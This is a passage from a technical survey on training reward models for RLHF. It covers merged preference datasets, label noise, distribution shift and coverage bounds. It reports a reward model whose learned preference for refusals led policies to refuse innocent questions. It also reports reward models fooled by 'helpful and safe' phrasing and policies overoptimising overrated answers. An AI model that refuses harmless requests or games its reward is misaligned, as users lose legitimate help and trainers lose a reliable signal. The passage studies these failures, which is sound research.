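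Comparisons also don't record how strongly each group prefers an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most users prefer answers that omit a grant for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher, even though the grant information matters a great deal to the minority and barely inconveniences the rest. The researchers prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit.

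### Large sources and small ones

The standard loss is an average over pairs, so a source's influence grows with the number of pairs it contributes. In the three-reply example, if the team with the helpfulness rule doubles its output, its share of the labels rises from 60% to 75%. A's average win rate becomes 0.75 and B's falls to 0.625, so A now ranks first, although neither team has changed its labelling rule.

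Dataset sizes usually reflect budgets and collection methods, and have little to do with how much each rule should count. Forming every possible pair from four rated responses gives six pairs per prompt, while showing annotators two responses gives one. HH-RLHF is itself unbalanced, with 118,000 helpfulness pairs and 42,000 harmlessness pairs in its training set, according to *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

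Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF to measure the effect of merging the two rules. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness pairs, one on the harmlessness pairs and one on both. They tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful response. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model for 3.7% and the model trained on both for 25.1%.

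The combined model also lost some accuracy on ordinary helpfulness pairs, where it scored 68.2% against 72.6% for the helpfulness model. The loss is modest given how often the two rules conflict, probably because the prompts in the two parts of HH-RLHF differ, so the model can often identify the applicable rule from the prompt. Many jailbreaks remove that clue by presenting a harmful request as an ordinary task. How much weight each rule had in the combined model is less clear, because Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the two parts as equal in size, which does not match the count by Lin and colleagues.

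### Refusals and other shortcuts

A labelling rule can also favour a particular kind of wording. Many prompts in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF are harmful requests, for which a refusal is often the better reply. A reward model can fit many of those labels by giving refusals high scores regardless of the question.

Lee and colleagues found this problem in a reward model trained on HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs. When they trained policies with a heavy weight on harmlessness, the policies refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model rewarded these refusals, while a different harmlessness model, which they had kept out of training, penalised them. The problem did not arise on BeaverTails, another safety dataset, because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is correct.

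The reward model had seen only harmlessness pairs, so merging did not cause this error. Adding the helpfulness pairs might have reduced it, because refusing to answer an ordinary question is rarely the more helpful reply. But the same kind of error can occur in a merged dataset whenever a surface feature distinguishes one source's preferred responses from its rejected ones. If the dataset includes pairs like Olmo 3's, where a large model's response is always preferred to a tiny model's, a reward model can lower its loss by recognising the larger model's style. It may then score that style too highly on prompts from other sources.

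Surface features can outweigh content. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model correctly preferred 2 August 1776 to 4 July as the date when the Declaration of Independence was signed. The experimenters then added a warning to the correct answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and a sentence to the wrong answer calling it helpful and safe. With these additions, the reward model preferred the wrong answer. Length has a similar effect, as the WorldPM results on longer and shorter answers showed.

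Neither result measures how much of a reward model's reliance on such features comes from any one source. Measuring that would require comparing reward models trained on the same mixture with and without that source.

### Label noise and filtering by score difference

Some labels are mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given enough data, random errors in people's judgements leave the ranking of responses intact if the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every response. But real datasets are finite, and errors are more common on some pairs than on others. Deliberate corruption can do more damage. Malik and colleagues flipped preferences in the Tulu 3 mixture to test robustness to noise, and the resulting reward models performed poorly.

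Lin and colleagues looked for noisy labels in HH-RLHF. They trained a reward model on the dataset and calculated the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair, which they call the preference difference. They had GPT-4 judge 512 of the pairs, 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 agreed with the original labels less than half the time, and its verdicts on the same pair often differed. In the fifth with the largest gaps, it agreed with 83% of the labels.

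Lin and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider both helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas the original annotators had judged each pair on one or the other. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from the different labelling rules rather than from noise, since an annotator could judge a pair correctly on one criterion and still disagree with GPT-4, which weighed both.

Collecting more labels for the same pair is one way to measure the uncertainty in a label, but it is expensive. Lin and colleagues calculate that it takes 81 to 97 labels to estimate the true split on a fairly close pair to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. Their cheaper alternative is to train a new reward model only on the pairs with the largest gaps. Unlike the agreement filters used for Skywork-Reward-V2, this method keeps a pair with a large gap even if the first reward model disagrees with its label.

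They tested the filter by training policies with the new reward models. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the responses that annotators had preferred in the test set, and the table shows how often it preferred the policy's answer.

| Policy | Before reinforcement learning | All pairs | Random subset | Pairs with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44% | 65% | 62% | 70% |
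| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 64% | 69% | 75% |

The best filtered sets contained 40–60% of the data. Results generally got worse when the filter removed too much, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference. The reported gains are probably somewhat too large, because the table shows each method's best result across the several proportions tested. The filtered and unfiltered reward models had similar pairwise accuracy, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the improvement.

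The filter is riskier when labels follow conflicting rules, because conflict also brings scores closer together. In the three-reply example, the gap is 0.31 between A and B, 1.24 between A and C, and 1.55 between B and C. A filter that keeps two-thirds of the pairs would discard every comparison between A and B. A reward model trained on the rest would still put B first, and the remaining data would no longer show that most labels rank A above B. Lin and colleagues guarded against a related problem by keeping the original ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness pairs, but this is possible only if the dataset records each pair's type.

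### Separate reward models

If the labelling rules were recorded, a developer can train a separate reward model for each, as Meta did for helpfulness and safety in Llama 2. Training one shared network with a separate output layer, or head, for each rule takes less compute. If the rules weren't recorded, the name of the source dataset or machine-written guidance like that used for Skywork-Reward-V2 may serve as a rough substitute.

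Separate models avoid the hidden averaging, but someone must then decide how to combine their scores. The usual method is a weighted sum, such as 0.7 times the helpfulness score plus 0.3 times the harmlessness score. These weights reflect the intended importance of each score only if the scores have a similar spread. If harmlessness scores range over ten points and helpfulness scores over two, harmlessness will affect the sum more despite its smaller weight.

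Trying out different weights also takes computing time. Lee and colleagues trained a separate 7-billion-parameter policy for each of 11 weightings, which took 102 GPU-hours in total. They also trained a single policy that is given the desired weighting in its prompt, such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful", which took 9 GPU-hours. On most of their tests, the single policy did at least as well as the 11 separate ones.

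A separate model also learns nothing about qualities its labelling rule leaves out. The harmlessness model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained picked the more helpful response 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. The yogurt case shows what can happen when such a model's score is given a large weight on ordinary prompts.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed their own method for datasets with no record of the labelling rule. Their reward model predicts a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. In one version, it predicts an average m and a spread s, and the probability that people prefer A to B is

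P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Responses that do well under one rule and badly under another should end up with a large spread. A second version, called categorical, divides the range of scores into fixed steps and predicts a probability for each step.

The spread can reveal a conflict that nobody recorded. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores the responses explained, and attributed the rest to hidden context. With the average-and-spread version, the responses explained 0.89 of the variation for the helpfulness pairs, 0.77 for the harmlessness pairs and 0.53 for the two together.

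A developer can also rank responses by a conservative estimate of their scores, such as the first percentile of each response's score distribution. Suppose a full answer to a risky question has an average score of 1.5 and a spread of 1.0, while a cautious answer has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.2. Their first percentiles are about −0.83 and 0.53, so the cautious answer ranks higher. The table shows the results for reward models trained on all of HH-RLHF.

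| Scoring method | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, ranked by first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The categorical version nearly halved the rate of harmful choices compared with a single score, but its accuracy was two points lower. All of the benefit came from the cautious ranking, since both versions did worse than a single score when responses were ranked by their average scores. The better version still made harmful choices more than three times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone. Cautious ranking is also biased, because it penalizes any response that divides people, including a good answer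 to a question on which they legitimately disagree.

### Weighting the sources

Another option is to keep a single score but multiply the loss on each pair by a factor that depends on its source. By Lin and colleagues' count, a weight of 2.8 on each harmlessness pair in HH-RLHF would give the two rules equal influence. This adds almost no computation to training, but it multiplies the effect of every labelling mistake in the smaller source.

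Changing the weight given to each labelling rule changes the compromise between them, but the rules still conflict. In the three-reply example, B ranks first when the two rules have equal weight, and A ranks first once the helpfulness rule has more than two-thirds of the total weight. Preference data cannot determine which weighting is right, so the developer has to choose one.

### Collections that gain from merging

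Despite these problems, combining two good datasets often helps. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the Tulu 3 mixture, the Skywork 80K set, and both together. The table shows average RewardBench 2 scores for the five starting models they trained in all three ways.

| Starting model | Tulu | Skywork | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
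| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |

Models trained on the combined data always scored higher than those trained on the better single source, by 1.5 to 8.8 points. The two datasets have different strengths. The Llama model, for example, scored 75.4 on factual accuracy with the Tulu data and 62.5 with the Skywork data, and the combination kept nearly all of the Tulu advantage, at 74.3. Qwen's large gain comes mostly from questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. On these questions, it scored 62.4 with the better single source and 87.6 with the combined data.

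Combining the datasets lowered some scores in ways the averages don't show. On the test of whether a response stays on topic, all five starting models scored 1.5 to 4.8 points lower when trained on the combined data than when trained on Skywork alone. Safety scores were lower for four of the five. Tulu has more than three times as many pairs as Skywork, so its pairs may have diluted the effect of Skywork's.

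The comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of size, because the combined set is larger than either source. Malik and colleagues found that using only part of the two datasets made results worse. The scores are also the best from several training runs. Still, the gains contrast with the results of the unfiltered merger in the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, probably because both datasets here were already known to train good models.

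Zhang and colleagues got a similar benefit with almost no losses. They started with 50,000 pairs from Preference-700K and added 33,000 of their own on answering questions from documents, describing structured data and summarising articles. OpenAI's o3 model labelled the new pairs by a rule that put most weight on completeness and on avoiding unsupported claims. Accuracy on the new tasks rose from 74.0% to 86.0%, about the same as for a reward model trained on the new pairs alone. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 85.4% to 86.1%, with small gains in every category.

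The new tasks are easy to recognise because each prompt includes a long source text or a block of data. A reward model can therefore apply one rule to these prompts and another to ordinary chat, and one score per response is enough. Conflicts are more likely when two sources apply different rules to similar prompts. A developer can look for such conflicts before merging by training a small reward model on each source and checking how often the two models rank the same responses the same way.

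## Why a reward model fitted to old responses misjudges new ones

A reward model can misrank new responses even when its preference data follows one labelling rule and contains no mistaken labels. Leike and colleagues described the problem in 2018. They wanted reward models to be accurate "off-policy", meaning on behaviour that the system in training has never shown, because the reward has to encourage good behaviour the system has not yet found and discourage bad behaviour before the system tries it. But machine-learning models usually make meaningful predictions only on inputs that resemble their training data.

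Their paper reproduces an example from Atari games in which experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's score for the new agent kept rising while the actual game score collapsed. McKinney, Duan and colleagues later studied the same kind of failure in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. In these failures, a learned reward that worked for one agent fails when reused to train another.

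Leike and colleagues also noted that a reward model could learn the correct reward if it had enough capacity and unlimited data from the right distribution, if necessary by storing a score for every possible input. Reused data come from the wrong distribution, and real reward models may lack the capacity. These two problems cause different errors, and more old data helps with only one of them.

### How new examples differ from old ones

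If models write the two responses in a preference pair independently, the probability of the pair is a product:

P(prompt) × P(response A | prompt) × P(response B | prompt) × P(label | prompt, A, B).

Each factor can change between the old data and the new use. The prompts differ when a team trains a reward model mostly on coding tasks and requests for information, as in the Skywork-Reward-V2 collection, and then uses it for a medical chatbot. The responses differ when models other than the policy wrote the training pairs. A policy trained in 2026 phrases and formats its answers differently from the Claude prototype behind HH-RLHF, so this gap exists before training starts.

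The policy's responses then shift during training toward those that the reward model scores highly, including some that it overrates. The KL penalty limits this shift.

Finally, the labelling rule can change. Annotators who were told to put safety first may have preferred a refusal where the new developer wants a careful answer. A reward model that reproduces the old labels perfectly will then misjudge even responses like those it was trained on.

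Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the correct label for each input the same. Changes in prompts and responses are of this kind, and they would not cause errors in a reward model that was right on every input. A change in the labelling rule, however, makes the old labels themselves misleading. The theorems below all assume a single labelling rule, so they describe the best case for a merged dataset.

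### A reward model too simple to be right everywhere

Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length and peaks at 300 words:

quality = −((length − 300) / 100)².

A 200-word answer scores −1 and a 100-word answer scores −4. The old responses run from 50 to 250 words, and annotators label them according to the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model is linear, so each additional word must change its score by the same amount.

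Within the old range of lengths, a longer response is always better. If the old lengths are evenly spread, the best-fitting slope is just under 0.03 points per word, and the reward model ranks every old pair correctly. The table compares the model's predictions with the true preferences.

| Lengths compared | People preferring the longer answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 words | 95% | 95% |
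| 200 and 250 words | 68% | 81% |
| 300 and 350 words | 44% | 81% |
| 400 and 500 words | 5% | 95% |

The reward model correctly ranks a 200-word response above a 100-word one, but wrongly ranks a 500-word response above a 400-word one. It misranks any pair whose lengths add up to more than 600 words. Its pairwise accuracy is 100% on the old responses, 50% on new ones spread evenly between 200 and 400 words, and 0% on new ones that all exceed 300 words. Testing it on held-out pairs from the old data would not reveal these errors.

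More data from the old range would only fix the slope more precisely. Ackermann and colleagues make this argument in general form. Write L_old(θ) for the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs from the old distribution, and L_new(θ) for its average loss on pairs from the current policy. Let θ_old be the parameters that minimise the first and θ_new those that minimise the second. By definition,

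L_new(θ_old) ≥ L_new(θ_new).

As the old dataset grows, the fitted parameters approach θ_old, but policy training needs θ_new. When the two differ, adding more old pairs does not remove the error. In the length example, θ_old is a positive slope, while θ_new is negative if the new responses all exceed 300 words. On comparisons of 400-word with 500-word responses, the old slope has an average loss of about 2.8, compared with 0.19 for the best linear reward and 0.69 for a 50/50 guess.

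The argument holds only if the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true reward everywhere. If some setting did, it would minimise the loss on both old and new responses, and training on enough old data could find it. Ackermann and colleagues assume that human preferences generally lie outside what a reward model can represent. They also derive an upper bound on the extra loss from using old data. Two terms in the bound do not vanish as the data grow, so the error may persist, but an upper bound does not prove that it must.

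They illustrate the effect with a small simulation. The policy picks points on a square, the true reward has several peaks, and the reward model is a neural network with only four hidden units. The network ranks points well near the starting policy, but its accuracy falls quickly as the policy moves, and the true reward rises and then declines. Refitting the network to the same labels, with more weight on points the current policy is more likely to pick, restores much of its accuracy. The old labels therefore still hold useful information about the new region, but the network is too small to fit both regions at once.

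When the datasets in a merged collection follow conflicting labelling rules, any reward model that gives one score per response is misspecified, even if it has billions of parameters. In the earlier example with a full answer, a cautious answer and a refusal, no set of three scores could match all the labels, and the top-ranked reply depended on how often each pair appeared. The best fit therefore depends on which responses the old models wrote, and a policy that produces a different mix would need a different fit.

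### Thin coverage

With an added length² term, the reward model in the length example could exactly represent the true quality, which is 0.06 × length − 0.0001 × length² plus a constant. Given unlimited pairs of answers between 50 and 250 words long, it would learn both coefficients and correctly rank a 400-word answer above a 500-word one, even though the training data would include no answers of either length.

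With limited data, the reward model may learn only part of the true curvature. Suppose it learns half, with coefficients of 0.045 and −0.00005. It still ranks every old pair correctly. Its predicted win rates are off by several percentage points, such as 75% instead of 68% for 250 words against 200, but these errors are too small to detect reliably with a small dataset. The error is much larger outside the range of the data. The learned reward peaks at 450 words and scores 450 words half a point above 350, when the true reward for 450 words is two points lower than for 350.

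Large neural networks can have the same weakness. Leike and colleagues point out that many of them use piecewise linear functions internally, so they extrapolate in straight lines far from their training data. Such a network could fit a curve to responses of 50 to 250 words and then continue it as a straight line for longer ones, so that the predicted reward grows without limit.

Researchers measure this risk with a coverage coefficient. One common definition compares how often the new policy and the old models give the same response:

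C = the largest value of π(y | x) / μ(y | x) over all prompts x and responses y,

where π is the new policy and μ is the distribution of the old responses. If the old models gave a certain answer once in 500 times and the policy gives it once in five, the ratio for that answer is 100. If the old models never gave it, C is infinite.

The coefficient limits how much the reward model's error can grow. Write e(y) for the error on response y. The average squared error under the new policy is

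Σ π(y) e(y)² = Σ μ(y) × (π(y) / μ(y)) × e(y)² ≤ C × Σ μ(y) e(y)².

The error on new responses is thus at most C times the error on old ones. It reaches that limit when all the error falls on the responses whose share grows most. Suppose the reward model is exact except that it overrates the once-in-500 answer by about 2.2 points. Its average squared error is 0.01 on the old responses and 1.0 under a policy that gives this answer one time in five.

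Training is likely to produce such a policy, because the policy gains reward by giving the overrated answer. Theorists measure the harm as regret, the difference in true reward between the best available policy and the one that training produces. In the example, a policy that always gave the overrated answer could lose up to 2.2 points of true reward per prompt, although the training error was tiny. Fluri, Lang and colleagues state in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Ackermann and colleagues cite the paper among the works that link overoptimisation to distribution shift.

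For long texts, the ratio of probabilities can be very large. If a policy makes each word of a 200-word answer just 10% more probable than the old models did, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.1 to the power of 200, or about 190 million. A bound with this factor is too loose to be useful, and it doesn't account for a reward model's ability to generalise from one answer to similar ones.

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, use a milder condition, which compares errors instead of probabilities. For every reward function that the model could learn, the average squared error on the best policy's responses must be at most C times the error on the old responses. (They first subtract the average score on the old responses, since a constant added to every score does not matter.)

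If quality in the length example really did rise in a straight line with length, an error in the fitted slope would cause a reward error that grows with distance from the average old length, 150 words. For a policy that always writes 500 words, the squared reward error would be about 37 times its average over the old responses. That makes the coefficient based on errors about 37, even though the ratio of probabilities is infinite because no old response has 500 words.

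This milder condition depends on realizability, the assumption that the model can learn the correct solution. Agarwal and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, the best solution does not depend on which prompts and responses are in the data. Assuming realizability therefore rules out misspecification error and leaves only coverage error. When quality peaks at 300 words, a straight line cannot represent it, so the assumption fails and the line's coefficient of 37 gives no guarantee.

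### Reward models fitted by maximum likelihood

Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is a form of maximum likelihood estimation. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out what this method can guarantee. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d numerical features of each response, and that all the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with this one reward. The weights and features are bounded, and the features are fixed and known, as if a developer trained only the last layer of a language model.

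Under these assumptions, the estimated weights approach the true ones at a rate of about √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons. But this rate holds only for a measure of error that counts a mistake in a feature's weight to the extent that the compared responses differ in that feature. If the two responses in every pair contain the same number of citations, for example, the data provide no information about the value of citations, so the weight on that feature can be badly wrong while the measured error is close to zero.

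Zhu and colleagues then constructed a case with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the dataset contains. For example, a response might appear in only one comparison and win it by luck. Maximum likelihood would push its score as high as the limits on the weights allow, and the policy would pick it every time, even after a million more comparisons between the other responses.

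Their remedy, pessimism, keeps every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data, instead of one estimate, and scores each policy by the lowest reward that any of these sets gives it. Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 1.0 ± 0.2, and a rarely compared response B has 1.6 ± 1.5. Maximum likelihood picks B, but the pessimistic method compares the lower bounds, 0.8 and 0.1, and picks A. This resembles the cautious ranking by first percentile that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, except that the spread here comes from a lack of data rather than from disagreement between labels.

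In the same four-response case, the regret of the pessimistic method shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. More generally, its regret is at most a constant times

Λ × √(d/n),

where Λ measures how well the compared pairs cover the features of the best policy's responses. The old data need not cover every possible response, only the good ones. A collection full of bad answers can therefore be large and still have poor coverage in this sense.

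Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor. To keep regret the same, a developer needs four times as many comparisons when Λ doubles and a hundred times as many when Λ is ten times as large. More old data can make up for thin coverage only if Λ is finite, and the amount needed grows with the square of Λ.

One-sided comparisons are also less informative. The bounds get worse when the gap between two responses can be large, because the logistic curve is nearly flat for large gaps. Its slope is 0.25 for evenly matched responses and about 0.045 when they are three points apart, so a win reveals little about the exact size of the gap. This is a reason against using pairs in which a very large model always beats a tiny one. Agarwal and colleagues' bound has a similar term, which favours a squared loss over the usual logistic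 one, and the squared loss did better in their small experiment on summarisation.

The pessimistic method is hard to apply to a neural network because the network's features change during training and its set of plausible weights is hard to compute. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty can be a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover. Researchers disagree about whether the penalty is strong enough.

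### Coverage for offline and online training

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) compared how much coverage DPO and the standard pipeline need when both learn from the same old pairs in *The Importance of Online Data*. They call DPO offline and the pipeline online because the pipeline uses fresh samples from the policy, although nobody adds new labels.

Their theorems assume that the reference model wrote the old responses, that one bounded reward decides all the labels, and that training finds the best policy for its objective. They also assume that the learned reward has a small average squared error, ε, on the reference model's responses. For both methods, the shortfall from the best policy is then at most a constant times

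C × √ε.

C appears without a square root because the proof compares two responses, each from a new distribution. For DPO, C must bound the ratio of probabilities for every possible policy, while for the online method it need only do so for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

DPO can fail without full coverage. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C, and people like A and B equally. DPO's loss depends only on how the policy changes the ratio of A to B. A policy that gives A 45% of the time, B 45% and C 10% therefore has the same loss as the reference model, and so does one that gives C 90% of the time and splits the rest equally between A and B. Song and colleagues also require the rewards implied by the policy to be nearly correct in absolute terms. This excludes the 90% policy, but a policy that sometimes gives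 C can still meet the requirement, even though its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

The online method avoids this because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so giving answer C increases the penalty. The method also needs bounded reward model scores, say between −R and R. The trained policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. Its gain in reward is at most 2R, so its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β.

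A real language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability, so C is finite, but it can be very large even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose the reference model gives a particular answer once in 220,000 times, and the reward model overrates it by one point while scoring all other answers equally. The best policy for the penalised objective multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/β) and then rescales. With β at 0.1, the overrated answer's probability rises to about 9%, roughly 20,000 times its original value, while the KL divergence is only about 0.8.

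Best-of-16 sampling has a larger divergence, about 1.8, but it can make an answer at most 16 times as likely, because the developer can only pick an answer that appears among the 16 samples. The KL divergence is an average, so it can stay low while one rare answer becomes common. For this reason, Song and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty cannot replace explicit pessimism when the data cover only the best policy. Zhu and colleagues are right that the penalty pushes in the same direction as pessimism, but the example suggests that it protects poorly against a single overrated answer.

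Merged collections also break the assumption that the reference model wrote the old responses. The ratio that matters then has two parts:

π / μ = (π / reference model) × (reference model / μ).

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, at least on average. Nothing in policy training limits how much the reference model differs from the models that wrote the collected responses. If those models rarely gave answers like the reference model's, the reward model may be inaccurate before the first update, and a stronger penalty would keep the policy close to responses that the reward model already scores inaccurately.

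Song and colleagues tested their explanation with a hybrid method that trains on old pairs with DPO but computes a KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy. When the task was summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the hybrid policy's summaries to the reference summaries 46.4% of the time with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, against 42.2% for plain DPO. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 50.5% and 44.4%. The hybrid policies also stayed closer to the reference model than the plain DPO policies did. The hybrid still did worse than published results for PPO, so computing the penalty on fresh samples probably explains only part of online training's advantage.

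### The case that both methods are equal

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) reports an opposing result. It starts by asking why training a reward model first should help, since the model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the old pairs it was trained on, and scoring fresh samples with it adds none.

Under idealised assumptions, fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it provably leads to the same set of solutions as fitting a policy directly to the preference data, whatever the coverage of the data. Every policy implies a reward, namely the logarithm of the probability it gives to a response. If the rewards that the reward model can learn are exactly those that the policies imply, then fitting a reward model and fitting a policy are the same problem. The result also assumes exact optimisation. A version with a reference model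 further requires that the best unrestricted solutions lie within the set of policies that the developer can train.

This is compatible with the theorems by Song and colleagues. Their online method does better than DPO because its reward model has bounded scores, while the rewards implied by DPO's policies are unbounded. They acknowledge that a reward model with unbounded scores could fail as DPO does, by giving an arbitrarily high score to an answer the data doesn't cover. The advantage also disappears if the two methods search exactly the same set.

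The equality did not hold in experiments. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models on the Reddit summarisation task, using the same starting model, human labels and DPO loss for both methods. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and a reward model trained on the old pairs selected the best and worst as a new pair. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred a policy's summary to a human-written one, averaged over three runs.

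| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO after supervised fine-tuning | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Longer training does not explain online DPO's advantage, because online DPO after supervised fine-tuning takes as many steps as one pass of offline DPO. Further experiments gave evidence against several other explanations, including better control of the distance from the reference model, but Swamy and colleagues say they cannot conclusively rule these out.

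One argument is that reward models and policies are not, in practice, learned by searching the same space, as is often assumed. The two may share an architecture and be able to represent the same functions, but neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, and judging a summary is often simpler than writing one. The reward model therefore finds a simple rule that fits the labels. Online training then looks only for policies that are best under such a rule, whereas DPO has to search all policies with the same limited data.

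Several results fit this account. When a policy with 6.9 billion parameters wrote summaries and a reward model picked the best, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters did about as well as one of the policy's own size. Online training also lost nearly all of its advantage when summaries were only two words long, which makes writing about as easy as judging. Online DPO won 23.2% of those comparisons and offline DPO won 21.9%. Online training gave no improvement when the labels depended on word overlap with a hidden reference summary, which makes judging about as hard as writing.

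These experiments are encouraging for reused data because a reward model trained only on old pairs improved a policy by scoring its new summaries. Its errors on those summaries therefore cannot have been overwhelming. But the prompts and the task stayed the same, and the policy went through only one round of online training. Using a merged collection for a new model and new tasks involves a much larger shift.

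The preference for simple rules can also cause errors. In the length example, "longer is better" is very simple and ranks every old pair correctly, so a network that learns simple functions first will probably learn this rule before it learns that quality peaks at 300 words. Pairwise accuracy on the old data would not reveal the mistake. Win rates would reveal it if the data contained enough comparisons of similar lengths, since people prefer 250 words to 200 only 68% of the time and the linear rule predicts 81%.

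## How much accuracy is lost on unfamiliar prompts and responses

In the length example, a reward model could rank every old pair correctly and every new pair wrongly. Losses in published tests are much smaller, often five to ten points of pairwise accuracy. These tests use fixed pairs, either familiar pairs with altered text or pairs from a dataset the reward model was not trained on. It can be hard to tell how much of a loss comes from reward model error, because the test labels can change along with the text.

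### Changing prompts and responses separately

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The test used human comparisons of summaries, a kind of data the model had trained on. To make the text unfamiliar, the researchers machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, and kept the original labels.

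They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A reward model's confidence on a pair is the win probability it gives to the response it scores higher. If it is 80% confident on each of 100 pairs but right on only 70, it is overconfident by ten points. The expected calibration error is the average size of this gap across ten groups of pairs with similar confidence, weighted by the number of pairs in each group.

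| Text translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts only | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Summaries only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with only 2.0 points for translating the prompts. If the model was overconfident in every group, its average confidence was about 87% on the original pairs and 86% on the translated summaries, so its confidence barely fell even though it made more mistakes. With translated prompts, average confidence fell to about 81%. Calibration improved because confidence fell more than accuracy did.

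In a second test, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words. When they changed a small share of the words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence. When they changed most of them, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. Overconfidence was therefore worst on slightly unfamiliar responses. Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected, which suggests that the model scored summaries largely without using the source text.

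Scrambling words is not presented as a realistic shift, and the label on a badly scrambled response may no longer be correct. Translation is a more natural shift, but it can also make the difference between two summaries less clear.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone, using −log(e^r(A) + e^r(B)), which is high when both responses score low. Given one translated and one original pair chosen at random, this measure identified the translated one 73% of the time for translated summaries and 63% for translated prompts, compared with 50% for guessing. The measure is likely weakened by its dependence on the overall level of the scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined for each prompt.

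Later calibration figures are hard to compare with these. On RewardBench, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a calibration error of 26.7% for a 32-billion-parameter baseline, and 10.6% and 5.2% for two versions of a model that predicts probabilities for different levels of quality. But it measures calibration on ratings of "bad", "normal" and "good", not on pairs. *WildReward* (2026) reports 2.8% on pairs from half of another benchmark, RM-Bench. Its developers had fitted the conversion from score gaps to confidence on the other half, so the result is weak evidence of calibration on unfamiliar text.

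*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) tested calibration under distribution shift for process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will succeed. The estimates were consistently too high, especially when a weaker language model was writing the solution. Several standard calibration methods did poorly on competition mathematics problems that differed from the data used to fit those methods.

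### Reward models and DPO's implicit reward

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared a separately trained reward model with the implicit reward of a policy trained with DPO. They trained each on HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena votes or UltraFeedback, starting from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They tested each on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets.

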